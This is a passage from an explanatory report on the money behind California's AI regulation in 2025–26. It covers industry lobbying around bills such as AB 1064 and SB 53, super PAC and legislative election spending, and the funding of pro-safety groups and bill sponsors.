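Newsom vetoed AB 1064, and Bauer-Kahan blamed lobbying money. She told a conference in February 2026 that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the session's last week, "so it didn't make it to the governor's desk". The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) described her figure as hard to verify but suggested she had a point, since Google's and Meta's spending had jumped in the second half of 2025 and both had listed AB 1064 in their filings. Meta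 had reported $219,800 for the first half, according to Wolffe in *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*, so about 95% of its lobbying spending that year came after June.

But her account of the money's effect is wrong. AB 1064 passed both houses and did reach Newsom's desk, so if the late lobbying made a difference, it swayed him rather than the legislature.

Newsom wrote that AB 1064's broad restrictions could lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of the technology. The industry had been making much the same case. Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill's definition of a companion would cover almost any AI tool, including educational ones. Newsom's reasons on SB 1047 had not matched the lobbyists' complaints well, but on AB 1064 they did. The lobbyists may have persuaded him, or they may have found the bill's real weakness. Newsom had also heard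 from the other side. Attorney General Rob Bonta backed the bill, and Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had called regulation in this area "essential".

Before SB 243 became law, late amendments removed third-party audits, exempted products such as video games and smart speakers, and delayed some of the requirements. Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight and the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch withdrew their support, while several trade groups that had opposed the bill came to accept it. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office was consulted on the amendments. Padilla defended the amended bill, saying that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. CCIA later praised SB 243 for protecting children without an "overbroad ban on AI products", but the American Innovators Network had asked Newsom to veto both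 bills.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 would have set rules for automated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on hiring or housing. It stalled in September 2025 after concerted opposition, and *Tech industry successfully blocks ambitious California AI bill* (Miller, 2025) treated this as proof that a "deep-pocketed" industry could block regulation even in California. The bill never reached Newsom, so there is no veto message to compare with the opponents' arguments.

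SB 53 and SB 243 became law after their authors dropped the audits and worked with the governor's office. The industry still opposed AB 1064 and AB 1018, and neither became law. So whether a bill became law seems to have depended on how far its author would compromise, although authors may compromise partly because of the threat of an expensive fight. The filings can't settle this, because several trade groups reported a single total that covered both AB 1064, which they wanted to stop, and SB 243, which they had come to support.

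### Election money in California

Leading the Future is the best-known of the industry's super PACs. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The AI search company Perplexity also contributed (Fortune, 2026). The group supports candidates of both parties who favour a single national framework for AI over separate state laws.

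That aim explains why it concentrated on Congress. WYSU (2026) reported that it had raised over $75 million and spent $23.5 million by June 2026, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it still held $31 million in July. Little of this kind of money went to California. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists about $1 million from "pro-innovation" super PACs in the state's US House races, supporting Democrat Jimmy Panetta and Republican Jay Obernolte, who both won.

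Other committees spent money on races for the state legislature, which writes California's AI bills. Meta's committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, had $20 million, but the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* described it as dormant in June 2026. California Leads, which got most of its money from Meta and Google, spent $17 million, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads and Grow California both backed moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones.

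Outside spending on legislative races had passed $128 million by 29 October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024. Tech interests gave at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). Companies have a good reason to spend this way because independent spending has no limit, while an individual may give a legislative candidate no more than $5,900 per election.

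Almost all the tech groups' favoured candidates won, and at least nine business-backed Democrats are going to the Capitol. One is Mark Pulido, a city councilmember from Cerritos, near Los Angeles. His main Democratic rival, the labour leader Ada Briceño, had the state party's endorsement and was well ahead of him in her campaign's internal polling in April. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him before the June primary. Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen provided most of it. Pulido's campaign spent $600,000, and two cardrooms spent $500,000 to help Briceño.

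Briceño said the money was "absolutely" why Pulido survived the primary. Losing candidates often say this, and an internal poll isn't independent evidence, but spending on that scale could easily have changed the result of a legislative primary. It is less clear that the nine winners will vote against AI regulation. Airbnb and Larsen have their own interests, and well-funded groups tend to pick candidates who can win. The new members have yet to vote on an AI bill.

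Some larger totals have even less to do with AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* describes gifts from 34 executives and investors and 14 of their spouses over a year and a half. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave nearly all his share to a group fighting a proposed tax on billionaires.

### Who pays for the safety side

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists another $30 million from undisclosed sources. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may take part in politics without naming its donors. This makes it less transparent about its donors than a super PAC such as Leading the Future, which has to name them.

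Fortune reported that "pro-safety" groups had spent $28 million by June 2026, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups. Public First Action's affiliates include one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, and in July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Molly White, a researcher and critic of the tech industry, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

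Public First Action, a nonprofit funded by Anthropic, also gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a group that backed Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to Transformer. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which Wiener wrote. The election came after SB 53 became law, so the donation can't explain what he put in the bill. But a legislator considering writing the next safety bill may well notice the money, just as Bracy said legislators notice Meta's. Safety groups spent another $1 million in a Los Angeles district, where their candidate, Angela Gonzales-Torres, beat Jimmy Gomez. If the whole gift to Abundant Future counts, the safety side put about $4.5 million into California's House races, compared with the industry's $1 million.

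Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety bill, lost his congressional primary even though a Public First affiliate spent more supporting him than the opposing side spent. By the day before the primary, the affiliate had spent $10.8 million and the opposing side had spent $8.1 million.

The organisations that sponsor California's safety bills work with much smaller sums. SB 53's three sponsors were Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project (Encode AI, 2025). Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, disclosed in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. In 2024 Encode received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the same network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*.

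The Omidyar Network has given more than $10 million to California groups in about a year and a half, Pluribus News reported. Recipients include Economic Security Project Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047, as well as Common Sense Media, TechEquity and Tech Oversight California. Some of the money went to research organisations and private companies, so the full $10 million is not comparable to the industry's lobbying totals. The network also funds Tech Policy Press, which disclosed this in Lima-Strong's article. The lobbying figures in that article come from public state filings.

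Kovacevich complained that a single funder had built "kind of an echo chamber" out of many nonprofits. He has a point about SB 53, which the Omidyar Network endorsed while publicly thanking Encode, TechEquity, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California for their work on it. The bill's long list of supporters therefore includes fewer independent groups than it seems to. The same is true of the opposition, since Google has paid both Kovacevich's Chamber of Progress and CCIA.
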